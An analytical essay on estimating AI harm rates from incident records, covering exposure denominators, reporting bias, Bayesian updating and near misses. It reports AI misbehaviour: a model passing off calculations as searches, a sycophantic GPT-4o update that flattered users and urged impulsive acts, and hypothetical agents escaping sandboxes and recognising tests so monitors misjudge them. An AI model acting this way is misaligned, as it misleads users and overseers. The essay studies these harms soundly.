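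The weakest assumption is that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and it matters more each year because ChatGPT's share of users has been falling. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. If other chatbots handled a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 and did not improve at all, the overall bad share would be about 42% instead of 33%, still down from 60%.

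Other chatbots may also attract more people in crisis. Character.AI, the largest service for talking to invented characters, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, and such services are popular with teenagers. If users of the other chatbots were three times as likely as ChatGPT users to discuss suicide, and those chatbots had not improved, the overall bad share would be about 49%. The direction of the trend is therefore fairly robust, but its size is uncertain. An average for all users also can't show whether things improved for teenagers on companion apps, who appear in many of the best-known cases.

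None of this measures injuries or deaths, and whether chatbots raise the suicide rate remains a separate question.

### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues use such estimates to assign one of four labels, depending on whether exposure and the harm rate are rising or falling. The examples in the table are invented and start from 10 million uses with 20 harms per million, for a total of 200 harms.

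| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Example | Total harm | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Up | Up | 20 million uses, 30 per million | 600 | Investigate urgently, and perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Up | Down | 40 million uses, 10 per million | 400 | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Down | Up | 5 million uses, 30 per million | 150 | Protect the people still exposed |
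| Receding | Down | Down | 5 million uses, 10 per million | 50 | Maintain whatever is working |

The labels describe direction, not size. Total harm doubles in the "mitigating" example and falls in the "concentrating" one. Self-driving cars and chatbot responses about self-harm are both labeled mitigating, but that doesn't mean 4 million bad responses are acceptable.

A simulation shows how certain a label is. The analyst gives each of the four estimates (harm and exposure in each year) an uncertainty factor, which for the chatbots was 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The software repeatedly draws random values from the resulting ranges and labels each draw, marking it unclassifiable if a trend is within about 5% of flat. The reported result was 58.6% of draws mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

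With these inputs, the simulation implies that the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation is higher than 58.6%. The harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and is nearly flat in the rest. The 58.6% is lower than 82% because the software adjusts for disagreement about direction. It subtracts 14 from 82, treats only the remaining 68% as classifiable, and divides that between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the original proportions. Most of the 31.6% comes from this adjustment, which is a defensible way of being cautious but makes the weights hard to interpret.

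The weights also depend on uncertainty factors that the researchers call rough estimates. Raising the factor for harm from two to three would cut the mitigating weight to about 39%. But the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, even though both came from the same user numbers, so errors in those numbers add to its uncertainty when in reality they would cancel. An evaluator would do better to vary the doubtful inputs directly, as with the other chatbots above.

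### When reporting changes

A steady reporting bias cancels out of a trend, but a changing one does not:

**change in records per use = change in harm rate × change in reporting probability**

If the harm rate falls to 0.56 times its old value, as in the chatbot estimate, while press interest doubles the reporting probability, records per conversation rise by about 11%. The California test of news records suggests that such shifts in reporting are common in databases built from press coverage.

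In June 2025 the US road safety regulator stopped requiring companies to report some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. The national crash figures for 2025 were therefore collected under two different rules, and comparing them with the 2024 figures could overstate how much self-driving cars improved.

An evaluator can estimate how much this matters by assuming that half of the 2025 crashes came under the new rule and that the rule removed 40% of those from the record. (According to Waymo, 41% of its reported crashes changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, so many of them were very minor.) The old rule would then have produced about 1,276 reports instead of 1,021. The rate would still have fallen, but from 9.4 to 6.8 per million miles rather than to 5.5.

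A better solution is to use an outcome that both rules cover. After the change, Waymo stopped comparing its total number of property damage and injury crashes with the human benchmark, but it kept the comparisons for injuries and airbag deployments because companies still have to report those.

### Where the denominator is missing

**Hiring.** Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. This doesn't help much in calculating a rate of discrimination, because an employer that uses AI to reject 100,000 applicants would count the same as one that uses it to sort ten. The denominator should be the number of applications that AI affects, which employers and vendors don't have to publish.

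For deepfake investment scams, the natural denominator is the number of attempts, which only the fraudsters know. Mengesha and colleagues considered using the number of American adults online, about 249 million, but that number has barely changed since 2023, so dividing by it would leave the trend almost the same as in the raw count.

The evaluator can still work out how much exposure would have to have grown to explain the trend. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose by about half between 2024 and 2025. If complaints roughly track the number of victims, and attempts rose by more than half, each attempt became less likely to succeed. Mengesha and colleagues think this is more likely than not, but they left the trend unclassified because they had no good measure of attempts.

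Failed cyberattacks are even harder to count, because a bank may never notice them or may deal with them privately. In Verizon's data on large financial firms, about 87% of recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed data breaches. Attackers surely succeed less often than that, but firms mostly call in outside investigators when data has been stolen, so the failed attacks are missing from the records.

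The count of successful attacks was also unreliable. Confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon didn't know the size of the firms in most of the sector's breaches, and the organisations supplying the data changed from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend in either harm or exposure, so they assigned no label.

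### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people made in that time, so the researchers tried to replace this missing denominator with a *proxy*, something measurable that should rise and fall with exposure. They used stars, a kind of bookmark on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They added up the stars for eight deepfake programs and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, assuming that old tools fall out of use.

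They then used a statistical model to test whether there were more incidents than the stars and Google searches for "deepfake" would predict. The excess jumped in March 2022 and stayed above average for the next 43 months. The raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023, so the adjustment moved the apparent turning point about a year earlier.

Whether the adjusted date is better depends on how well stars track use. Stars reflect programmers' interest in a tool, not how often anyone used it, and they leave out people who make deepfakes with commercial apps or with chatbots such as Grok. If a program remained popular but stopped attracting new stars, its estimated use would halve in two years, and the same number of incidents would look like a doubling of the rate. The broad result was the same with half-lives of 6 and 12 months and with several other settings, but all of these versions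 relied on stars, so their agreement can't show that stars are a good proxy.

Correcting for Google searches is also risky. Searches may rise because journalists are excited or because more people are being harmed. In the second case, the correction removes part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

### Expert panels

Abraham and colleagues wanted to place each kind of harm in one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics:

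- *No evidenced occurrence*: no recorded incidents.
- *Rare occurrence*: scattered incidents at a very low rate.
- *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: incidents growing faster than use.
- *Endemic and unmitigated*: a steady, high rate.
- *Endemic and mitigated*: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
- *Rare and mitigated*: infrequent, mild incidents under effective controls.

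Unlike the four trajectories, the phases reflect the rate's level as well as its direction, so they are more informative but require more data. The automatic rules for assigning phases put self-driving cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025. By definition, incidents in that phase are growing faster than use, but the mileage data had ended the previous November, so the classification was based on incident counts.

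The six-phase rules classified deepfakes as "endemic and mitigated" for the period after March 2022. The researchers overrode this and chose "unmitigated", because nobody had shown that any outside intervention had reduced the underlying risk. They may well be right, but this is a policy judgement that the incident data can't settle, and a government would need to respond differently to each label.

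The paper concludes that a panel of experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. Experts can read the incident reports, notice that a company has entered a new city, and ask whether a proxy makes sense. They can also consider whether anyone can act. For example, Uber suspended its self-driving programme after a fatal crash in 2018, but no company or regulator can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have already copied.

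People will make such claims anyway, and others will repeat them. In 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later *The Guardian* reported the post as a study. A panel that published its reasoning would give journalists better-supported claims to quote.

A panel's judgement can still be wrong if its assumptions about exposure are wrong. To show how experts might reason about self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. An expert who starts from that assumption will probably attribute a rise in crashes to extra driving even if a bad software update caused it. Panel members should therefore state separate estimates of exposure and the harm rate, with the evidence for each, before they agree on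 a phase.

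## Updating the prediction

Once evaluators have a count of harms and a measure of exposure, they can decide how far to move the developer's prediction. Twenty incidents should change a rough guess a lot and a well-tested forecast much less. Evaluators can calculate the change with Bayesian statistics, starting from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what someone believed about the harm rate before seeing the incidents. Combining the prior with the data gives a *posterior*, which describes what that person should believe afterwards.

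### The arithmetic

Suppose a developer predicts 1 harm per million uses and considers anything from 0.1 to 10 plausible, which we can read as a 95% range. People then use the system 100 million times, and the evaluator finds 20 incidents. The calculation needs these symbols:

- λ (lambda) is the harm rate per million uses, which nobody knows;
- E is the exposure in millions of uses, here 100;
- p is the reporting probability;
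- y is the number of recorded incidents, here 20;
- a and b set the shape of the prior.

If harms occur independently and at a steady rate, the number on record follows a *Poisson distribution* with mean λpE:

**probability of y records = e^(−λpE) × (λpE)^y / y!**

For the prior, statisticians often choose a *gamma distribution*, which allows only positive rates and has a density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Multiplying this by the Poisson probability adds y to the first exponent and pE to b in the second, so the posterior is another gamma distribution:

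**prior mean = a / b**

**posterior mean = (a + y) / (b + pE)**

The prior counts as much as observing *a* incidents in *b* million uses. Setting *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0.4 gives a 95% range of 0.09 to 9.7, close to the developer's range. This prior is weak, equivalent to observing about one incident in 400,000 uses.

If every harm was reported (p = 1), the posterior mean is 21.1 / 100.4, or 0.21 per million, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.31. The data alone would give 0.20, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.31, so the prediction has almost no influence on the result. The top of the plausible range is now about 2.4 times the bottom, down from 100 times before release.

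(This gamma distribution has its middle at about 2, not 1. A *log-normal* prior, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fits the developer's forecast exactly but needs a computer. It also gives 0.21.)

A confident prior gives a very different result. If the developer had been sure that the rate was between 0.8 and 1.2, a and b would both be about 100, and the posterior mean would be 0.6, with an interval of 0.5 to 0.7. That interval excludes both the prediction and the observed rate. The prediction implied 100 incidents and 20 were recorded, so the evaluator should find out what is wrong with the prediction or the record before averaging them.

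A developer's past errors are a better guide to how wide the prior should be than how confident the developer feels. Most of the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was wrong by a factor of 21. Those forecasts were of misbehaviour, so a forecast of actual harm should have a wider range. Language models may be a poor source of ranges. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared nine cybersecurity experts with language models playing the part of experts, and the models' estimates showed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI.

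The Poisson model can also make the data look more informative than they are, because incidents often come in clusters. If the 20 incidents came from five faulty updates that caused four each, the evaluator has observed only five independent events. The interval from the data alone would then be about 0.06 to 0.47 instead of 0.12 to 0.31. For this reason, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than the Poisson does.

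### When the reporting probability is unknown

Now suppose the evaluator knows only that p, the fraction of harms that are reported, is between 1% and 20%. The 20 incidents then imply a rate of 0.2 / p per million, which is 1 per million if 20% are reported and 20 per million if 1% are. The developer's prediction, which would be five times too high if every harm were reported, could therefore be anywhere from exactly right to 20 times too low.

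The table combines the log-normal prior with different kinds of evidence. Where the reporting probability is unknown, the table uses a distribution that is uniform over the range on a logarithmic scale, so 1% to 2% is as likely as 10% to 20%.

| Evidence | Middle estimate per million | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction alone | 1 | 0.1–10 |
| 20 incidents in 100 million uses, all harms reported | 0.21 | 0.13–0.31 |
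| 20 incidents in 100 million uses, 1–20% reported | 2 | 0.8–11 |
| 2,000 incidents in 10 billion uses, 1–20% reported | 2 | 1.0–12 |
| 20 incidents in 100 million uses, and a study of reporting | 3.5 | 1.7–7 |

Collecting a hundred times as many incidents does not usefully narrow the estimate of total harm. The evaluator would know the rate of *recorded* harm very precisely, but would still have to divide it by the fraction of harm that gets recorded, which could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. The middle estimate stays near 2 only because a rate of 20 was unlikely under the developer's prior. Someone who distrusts the developer should ignore that prior and report a range of 1 to 20.

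For the last row, imagine that researchers identify 200 victims through hospitals and find ten of them in the database, a reporting probability of about 5%. That one study narrows the range far more than 1,980 extra incidents do. It only works if the 200 resemble other victims, and people who reach a hospital are probably more likely than most to appear in the news. (The earlier section on how many people were harmed covers other ways to estimate under-reporting.)

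The OWASP analysis had a similar problem with its own software. Its correction for missed cases depended on the share of true cases its language models had found, but for 16 of its 20 categories nobody had measured that share on incidents from AIAAIC. For those categories, the analysis assumed a share of about 1%, with a distribution from roughly 0.03% to 3.6%, so the correction could be anything from 28-fold to 4,000-fold. Because of this uncertainty and doubts about how many of the labels were correct, the plausible ranks of some categories spanned ten or more places.

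### When there are no incidents

If the true rate is λ, the chance of an empty record is e^(−λpE). This falls to 5% when λpE is about 3, which gives the *rule of three*:

**upper 95% limit on the harm rate = 3 / (p × E)**

If 10 million uses produce no recorded incidents and every harm is reported, the rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3 per million uses. If only 5% of harms are reported, the rate could be as high as 6 per million, which is six times the developer's prediction.

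In that second case, as with the invented chatbot in the first section, an empty record would not be surprising even if the prediction were exactly right. The evaluator would need 60 million uses with no recorded incidents to rule out a rate of 1 per million.

The gamma update also works when no incidents have been recorded. With a = 1.1 and b = 0.4, the mean falls from 2.75 to 0.11 under complete reporting, but only to 1.2 if 5% of harms are reported. The data alone would give an implausible estimate of zero in both cases.

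Williams and colleagues also had to handle zero counts. Before release, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of traffic, the limit the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations. When a known category had no cases in a sample, they added half a case so they could still calculate how far the forecast was from the real rate. Zero cases in 100,000 conversations therefore became 0.5 per 100,000. Readers should check whether such a figure represents any real cases.

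### When the model or its users change

These updates assume a constant incident rate, but developers replace models and add safeguards every few months, which makes old incidents weaker evidence about the current system. One simple remedy is to multiply both the old incident count and the old exposure by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding the new data.

Suppose the developer replaces the model that had 20 incidents in 100 million uses, and the new one has two in 40 million. With complete reporting and the same gamma prior, the results are:

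| Weight on the old data | Mean rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.10–0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03–0.21 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.18 |

A low weight on the old data seems right here, because at the old rate of 0.2 the new model would have had eight incidents on average, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 1.4%. But the evaluator should first correct the new count for reporting delays, since recent incidents may not be in the record yet. It is also better to choose the weight before seeing the new data, based on what changed. A new safeguard against this particular harm is a good reason to choose a weight near zero, while a change to the app's design may not justify discounting the old data at all.

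The release date isn't always the right place to divide old evidence from new. In OpenAI's data, the typical category of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than it changed between successive models. (For the most variable categories it was the other way round, and changes to the standing instructions may explain some of the variation.)

Williams and colleagues also tested forecasts based on older conversations. They generated new replies to chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the resulting forecasts with those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The average error was a factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for the recent traffic. A likely reason, given on OpenAI's alignment blog, is that people now use AI differently. Older evidence still seems useful, but it should be given less weight.

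If only the mix of users has changed, the evaluator can improve on a general discount by reweighting the old incidents by user group. Suppose the harm rate is 1 per million uses for adults and 5 per million for minors, and minors' share of use rises from 10% to 30%. The overall rate should rise from 1.4 to 2.2 per million, even if the system is as safe as before for each group. The old incidents are still good evidence about both groups.

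### Larger risk models

The gamma update works for a single kind of harm that happens fairly often. A risk such as AI-assisted cybercrime depends on a chain of events, and incidents usually provide evidence about only some of those events. For these cases, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. When new evidence makes one of the inputs less uncertain, the estimate of the final harm becomes less uncertain too.

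The cyber study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine such networks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If 100 attackers each try ten times a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000, there are 50 successful attacks and $10 million of damage a year. Incidents inform the four parts unequally:

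| Part of the model | What incident records can say about it |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Little, because one group can cause many incidents |
| Attempts per attacker | Little, because failed attempts rarely reach the record |
| Probability of success | Something, but only alongside a count of failures |
| Damage per success | A good deal, although large losses are more likely to be recorded |

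The third row is easy to get wrong. The networks describe probabilities with *beta distributions*, which are convenient because they can be updated by adding the observed successes and failures to those in the prior. A prior worth one success and 19 failures gives an estimate of 5%. If a company logs four successes in 180 attempts, the estimate becomes 5 / 200, or 2.5%. An evaluator who has only a news archive with the four successes would get 5 / 24, or 21%, because the 176 failures are missing.

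Srivastava and Sah (2026) present a useful framework in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, but make a related mistake. They split expected loss into the probability that a system fails, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. This separates a model's errors from the oversight that might catch them, and each part can be updated as incidents accumulate. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They assume a 0.9 probability that a failure leads to harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, then solve for the probability of failure and get 0.98. But this treats one actual loss as the average loss and leaves out every update that went smoothly. The incident is decent evidence of how bad such a failure can be, but almost no evidence of how often updates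 fail.

How much incidents narrow the final estimate depends on which quantities they measure. If each of the four parts of the cyber model is independently uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the total damage is uncertain by a factor of nine. If incidents narrow the damage per success to within a factor of 1.5, the total is still uncertain by a factor of seven. But if they also establish the yearly number of successful attacks to within a factor of two, the total is uncertain by a factor of only about 2.2, even if nobody knows how many attackers there are. For a common harm, it is therefore often better to estimate the number of successes directly and use the network to understand why that number changes.

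Some networks can't use all the evidence that incidents provide. The cyber models estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, and the researchers warn that they can't be used for arbitrary inferences, such as estimating the chance of succeeding at one step given success at another. The researchers also estimate the baseline, a world without AI-assisted attackers, mostly from older statistics, because newer incidents would include AI's effect.

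*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that putting numbers on a forecast makes it easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply cyber damage by ten and yearly losses don't rise, something in the model needs fixing. A forecast of "significantly" more damage is much harder to disprove.

### What developers commit to

The largest developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria and found little commitment to this kind of updating. No company scored above 10% for using red-teaming results in its risk models. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less for tracking changes in risk outside the company, such as changes in what attackers can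 do. Google DeepMind scored highest on that criterion with 50%, followed by Meta with 25%.

Red-teaming often takes place before release, so the first result is only indirect evidence of how companies would treat incidents. A more basic problem is that none of the frameworks gave probability or severity scores for its risk models, so outsiders have no number to update. The frameworks were assessed on their written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice. Regulation doesn't yet solve this problem. The EU's code of practice requires developers of the most capable models to collect and analyse data after release but, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, doesn't specify a method.

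### Disasters that have not happened

When a disaster has never occurred, the incident count is zero, and usually the most we can do with it is apply the rule of three. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on that risk. Under-reporting is less of a concern here because such an attack would probably be noticed. But four years without one would rule out only average rates above about 0.75 a year, and AI models were weaker in the earlier years.

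In aviation, for example, waiting for the data would be impractical. According to the same paper, the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this from its flight record alone, an aircraft type would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one plane.

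Engineers can instead break the disaster into smaller failures that do happen. Touzet and colleagues describe how nuclear engineers use records of component failures, tests and expert judgement to estimate the chance of a meltdown. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million gets past both. But if the trick that defeats the first always defeats the second, one in 1,000 does. Incidents involving one safeguard can help engineers estimate its failure rate, but they provide little evidence about whether the two fail together.

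Tests can sometimes be used to estimate the rate of failures that are too rare to estimate from recorded incidents. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling conversations in which a serious failure is more likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens only in a risky kind of conversation that makes up one in 10,000 of the total, and one in 1,000 of those risky conversations goes wrong. The overall rate is one in 10 million, so a random sample of a million conversations would probably contain no failures. A sample of 100,000 risky conversations would contain about 100. The method requires knowing which conversations are risky, so it doesn't help with failures nobody has imagined.

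Some industries also set requirements that don't depend on a probability. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the worst AI risks, but acknowledge that developers don't understand current models well enough to provide them.

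### Near misses as warnings

A near miss shows that part of the path to a disaster is real, and near misses are usually much more common than the disasters themselves. Wei and Heim place them one step before harm in a sequence that begins with a flaw in the system and continues with a situation that exposes it. If an AI agent repeatedly gets out of its restricted environment and a monitor stops it each time, we know that the first safeguard fails. We can then write:

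**expected disasters a year = near misses a year × chance that the last safeguard fails**

(Strictly, the first term should include the events that got past the last safeguard, but these are few if it usually works.)

The second term is harder to estimate. Suppose there are 50 such escapes in a year and the monitor catches all of them. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be up to 6%, so the near misses alone are compatible with anything from zero to three disasters a year. If the developer also stages 3,000 escapes and the monitor catches every one, the upper limit on its failure rate falls to 0.1%, or one disaster every 20 years. This lower limit assumes that the staged escapes resemble the real ones, which is doubtful because the model might recognise a test.

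If AI systems had a fixed ratio of near misses to harm, an evaluator could estimate harm by counting near misses and dividing by that ratio. The best-known ratio of this kind comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer, who wrote in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury.

There is little reason to think it does. The two estimates from Wei and Heim given earlier disagree widely. For 1,000 near misses, a ratio of 300 to one implies about three harms, while the ratio in the hospital study implies about 220.

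Using a fixed ratio also means assuming that minor and major events have the same causes. A chatbot's frequent mistakes about dates are poor evidence of whether it would help someone make a weapon. Fixing those mistakes would reduce the number of minor events without making the chatbot less likely to help make a weapon.

A rise in near misses can mean that the system is behaving worse, that people are using it more, or that the monitor has improved. I would use near misses to update the estimated probability of the step they test, such as an escape, but not count them as harms.

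### Acting early or waiting

If the risk of a disaster can't be determined from recorded incidents, someone has to decide whether to act without that evidence. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons to act early. The aviation and nuclear power industries improved by learning from accidents, but an AI disaster might be irreversible or affect the whole world, leaving no chance to learn from it. Capabilities may also improve faster than safeguards, models may conceal what they can do, and competition may push companies to move quickly. Wei and Heim add an argument from *normal accident theory*, which holds that severe accidents in sufficiently complex systems are inevitable over time.

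The case for waiting is that early measures have drawbacks and may target the wrong risk. Cohere, one of the 12 developers, left nuclear and radiological risks and autonomous AI out of its framework because it considered the research on their likelihood immature and often unclear about how the harm would happen. Waiting also provides useful evidence when harms are common and limited. A service with 100 million uses a month, a harm rate of 1 per million and 5% reporting would generate about 60 records in a year, enough to show what goes wrong and whether a remedy works. Restricting the service before those records accumulate could also deprive people of its benefits, including any protection from harm.

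These arguments mostly concern different harms, and the hard cases are rare disasters whose probability is disputed. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and a safeguard that halves its probability costs $200 million a year. If the probability is 1% a year, the safeguard saves an average of $500 million a year and is worth buying. If it is 0.01%, the safeguard saves only $5 million a year and is not. Ten years without a disaster would do little to settle the dispute, because the chance of such a run is 90% at the higher probability and 99.9% at the lower one. The decision therefore depends on the prior, and the two sides would do better to debate the reasoning behind it than to wait for more incident data.

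There is weak evidence that early action works better. Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes and found that the adjusted risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, while broader efforts such as the EU AI Act had no measurable effect or were followed by a rise. They suggest that a platform can block content in a way that a general law can't. But recorded deepfake incidents were close to zero until 2023, so TikTok's policy had very little to reduce. The result also depends on GitHub stars as the measure of use.

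A developer can sometimes avoid the choice by releasing a system to a small group first and monitoring it closely, which limits the damage while the evidence builds up. If the developer could detect every harm, three million uses without one would be enough to rule out a rate above 1 per million, compared with 60 million uses if it detected only 5% of harms. This approach works much less well for harms that a small release can't contain, such as the theft of a model's weights. For those, the developer has to decide before there is any record of incidents.

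## Finding out what the tests before release missed

If a harm turns out to be 20 times as common as expected, the developer can update the prediction but still has to find out why it was wrong.

Suppose a developer expects its chatbot to give users 10 dangerously wrong medicine doses a month, and the logs later show 200. The prediction had three parts, which the developer can check separately:

| | Predicted | Found | Error |
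|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about doses per month | 100,000 | 400,000 | 4-fold |
| Replies that contain a dangerous dose | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| Share of those that the safety filter lets through | 10% | 50% | 5-fold |
| **Dangerous doses that reach users** | **10** | **200** | **20-fold** |

The test of the model was accurate, so improving it would not help. The developer misjudged how people would use the system, and the filter failed five times as often as expected. If the second row had been wrong instead, the developer would need a better test.

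A table like this has no row for a harm that nobody listed, such as the chatbot misidentifying loose pills in photos that users send. It's worth first checking whether the developer's list of risks included the harm. Outsiders usually see only a few cases from the bottom row, which may show that a prediction was too low but not which part was wrong.

### Predicted and measured rates

The forecasts by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI can be checked this way. The team registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. After the release, the team improved the method and registered new predictions on April 20, a day before any of them looked at the results. The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

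| Behaviour | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2-fold |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5-fold |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6-fold |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7-fold |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0-fold |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of 1.5-fold across several models, and states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The measured rates come from a language model that graded the replies. If the grader missed half the cases both before and after release, the forecast would still look accurate.

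Calculator hacking (passing off browser calculations as searches) first appeared with GPT-5.1, when it wasn't on OpenAI's list. An automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release, but OpenAI ran that search only afterwards. By GPT-5.4 it was on the list, but the forecast for it was still far too low.

To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues made two comparisons. They replayed GPT-5.4's conversations in the simulator and compared the result with the real rate, which isolates errors in the simulator. They also compared simulations based on GPT-5.4's conversations with those based on GPT-5.2's, which isolates changes in use. Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated test replies through different software from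 the live product, a problem it has since fixed.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had no such forecast for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing before release.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

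The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI trusted the user trial over the testers and released the update on April 24 and 25.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day.

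OpenAI therefore knew that sycophancy was a harm but had not tested for it. The user trial was misleading because flattery tends to earn good ratings. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. OpenAI also misjudged how people used the product. It says that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

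OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testers, and block releases over problems such as deception or personality even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment. It doesn't include the rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much more sycophantic the model became.

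Adding a test for a harm doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of its rate. In May 2025, OpenAI's release process did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. By the time of GPT-5.4, emotional reliance was one of the 20 forecast categories, but the measured rate was three times the forecast.

### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

Researchers outside the companies mostly have to work from published reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* uses them to study what goes wrong when AI harms children. It covers 1,331 incidents in which AI played a material part and which harmed, or plausibly could have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

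Two researchers coded each incident for one harm to the child, one harm to wider society, and one *failure mode*, meaning the way the system or the people around it went wrong. If an incident had several failures, they chose the one closest to the harm.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 59% | Violating the norms of the setting (398) |
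| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private data |

The most common harms to children concerned their dignity and how AI depicted them (475 incidents), followed by psychological harm (409). Sexualised depiction and sexual exploitation together made up a third of all the incidents.

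The researchers measured their agreement on 150 incidents with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does. Alpha was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures. By convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and 0.67 is about the lowest value that supports even tentative ones. The totals in the table may be somewhat more reliable than these values suggest, because the categories the researchers most often had trouble telling apart fall in the same row. They had most trouble distinguishing norm violations from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use.

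The study works through three cases:

- **Almendralejo, Spain, 2023.** Students used a "nudification" app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The study codes this as malicious use. The girls never used the app, so checking users' ages would not have protected them.
- **Character.AI, 2024.** A 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot. The study codes the failure as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, and points out that a conversation can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a rule.
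- **A high school near Baltimore, 2025.** A weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The study codes this as a model failure, but attributes its severity to the lack of any human check before police responded.

### Do the counts show that benchmarks fail?

The researchers conclude that tests of the model alone can't anticipate the harms most often documented for children. This is plausible, but the incident counts are weak evidence for it, because they ran no benchmark and didn't check which tests the models involved had passed.

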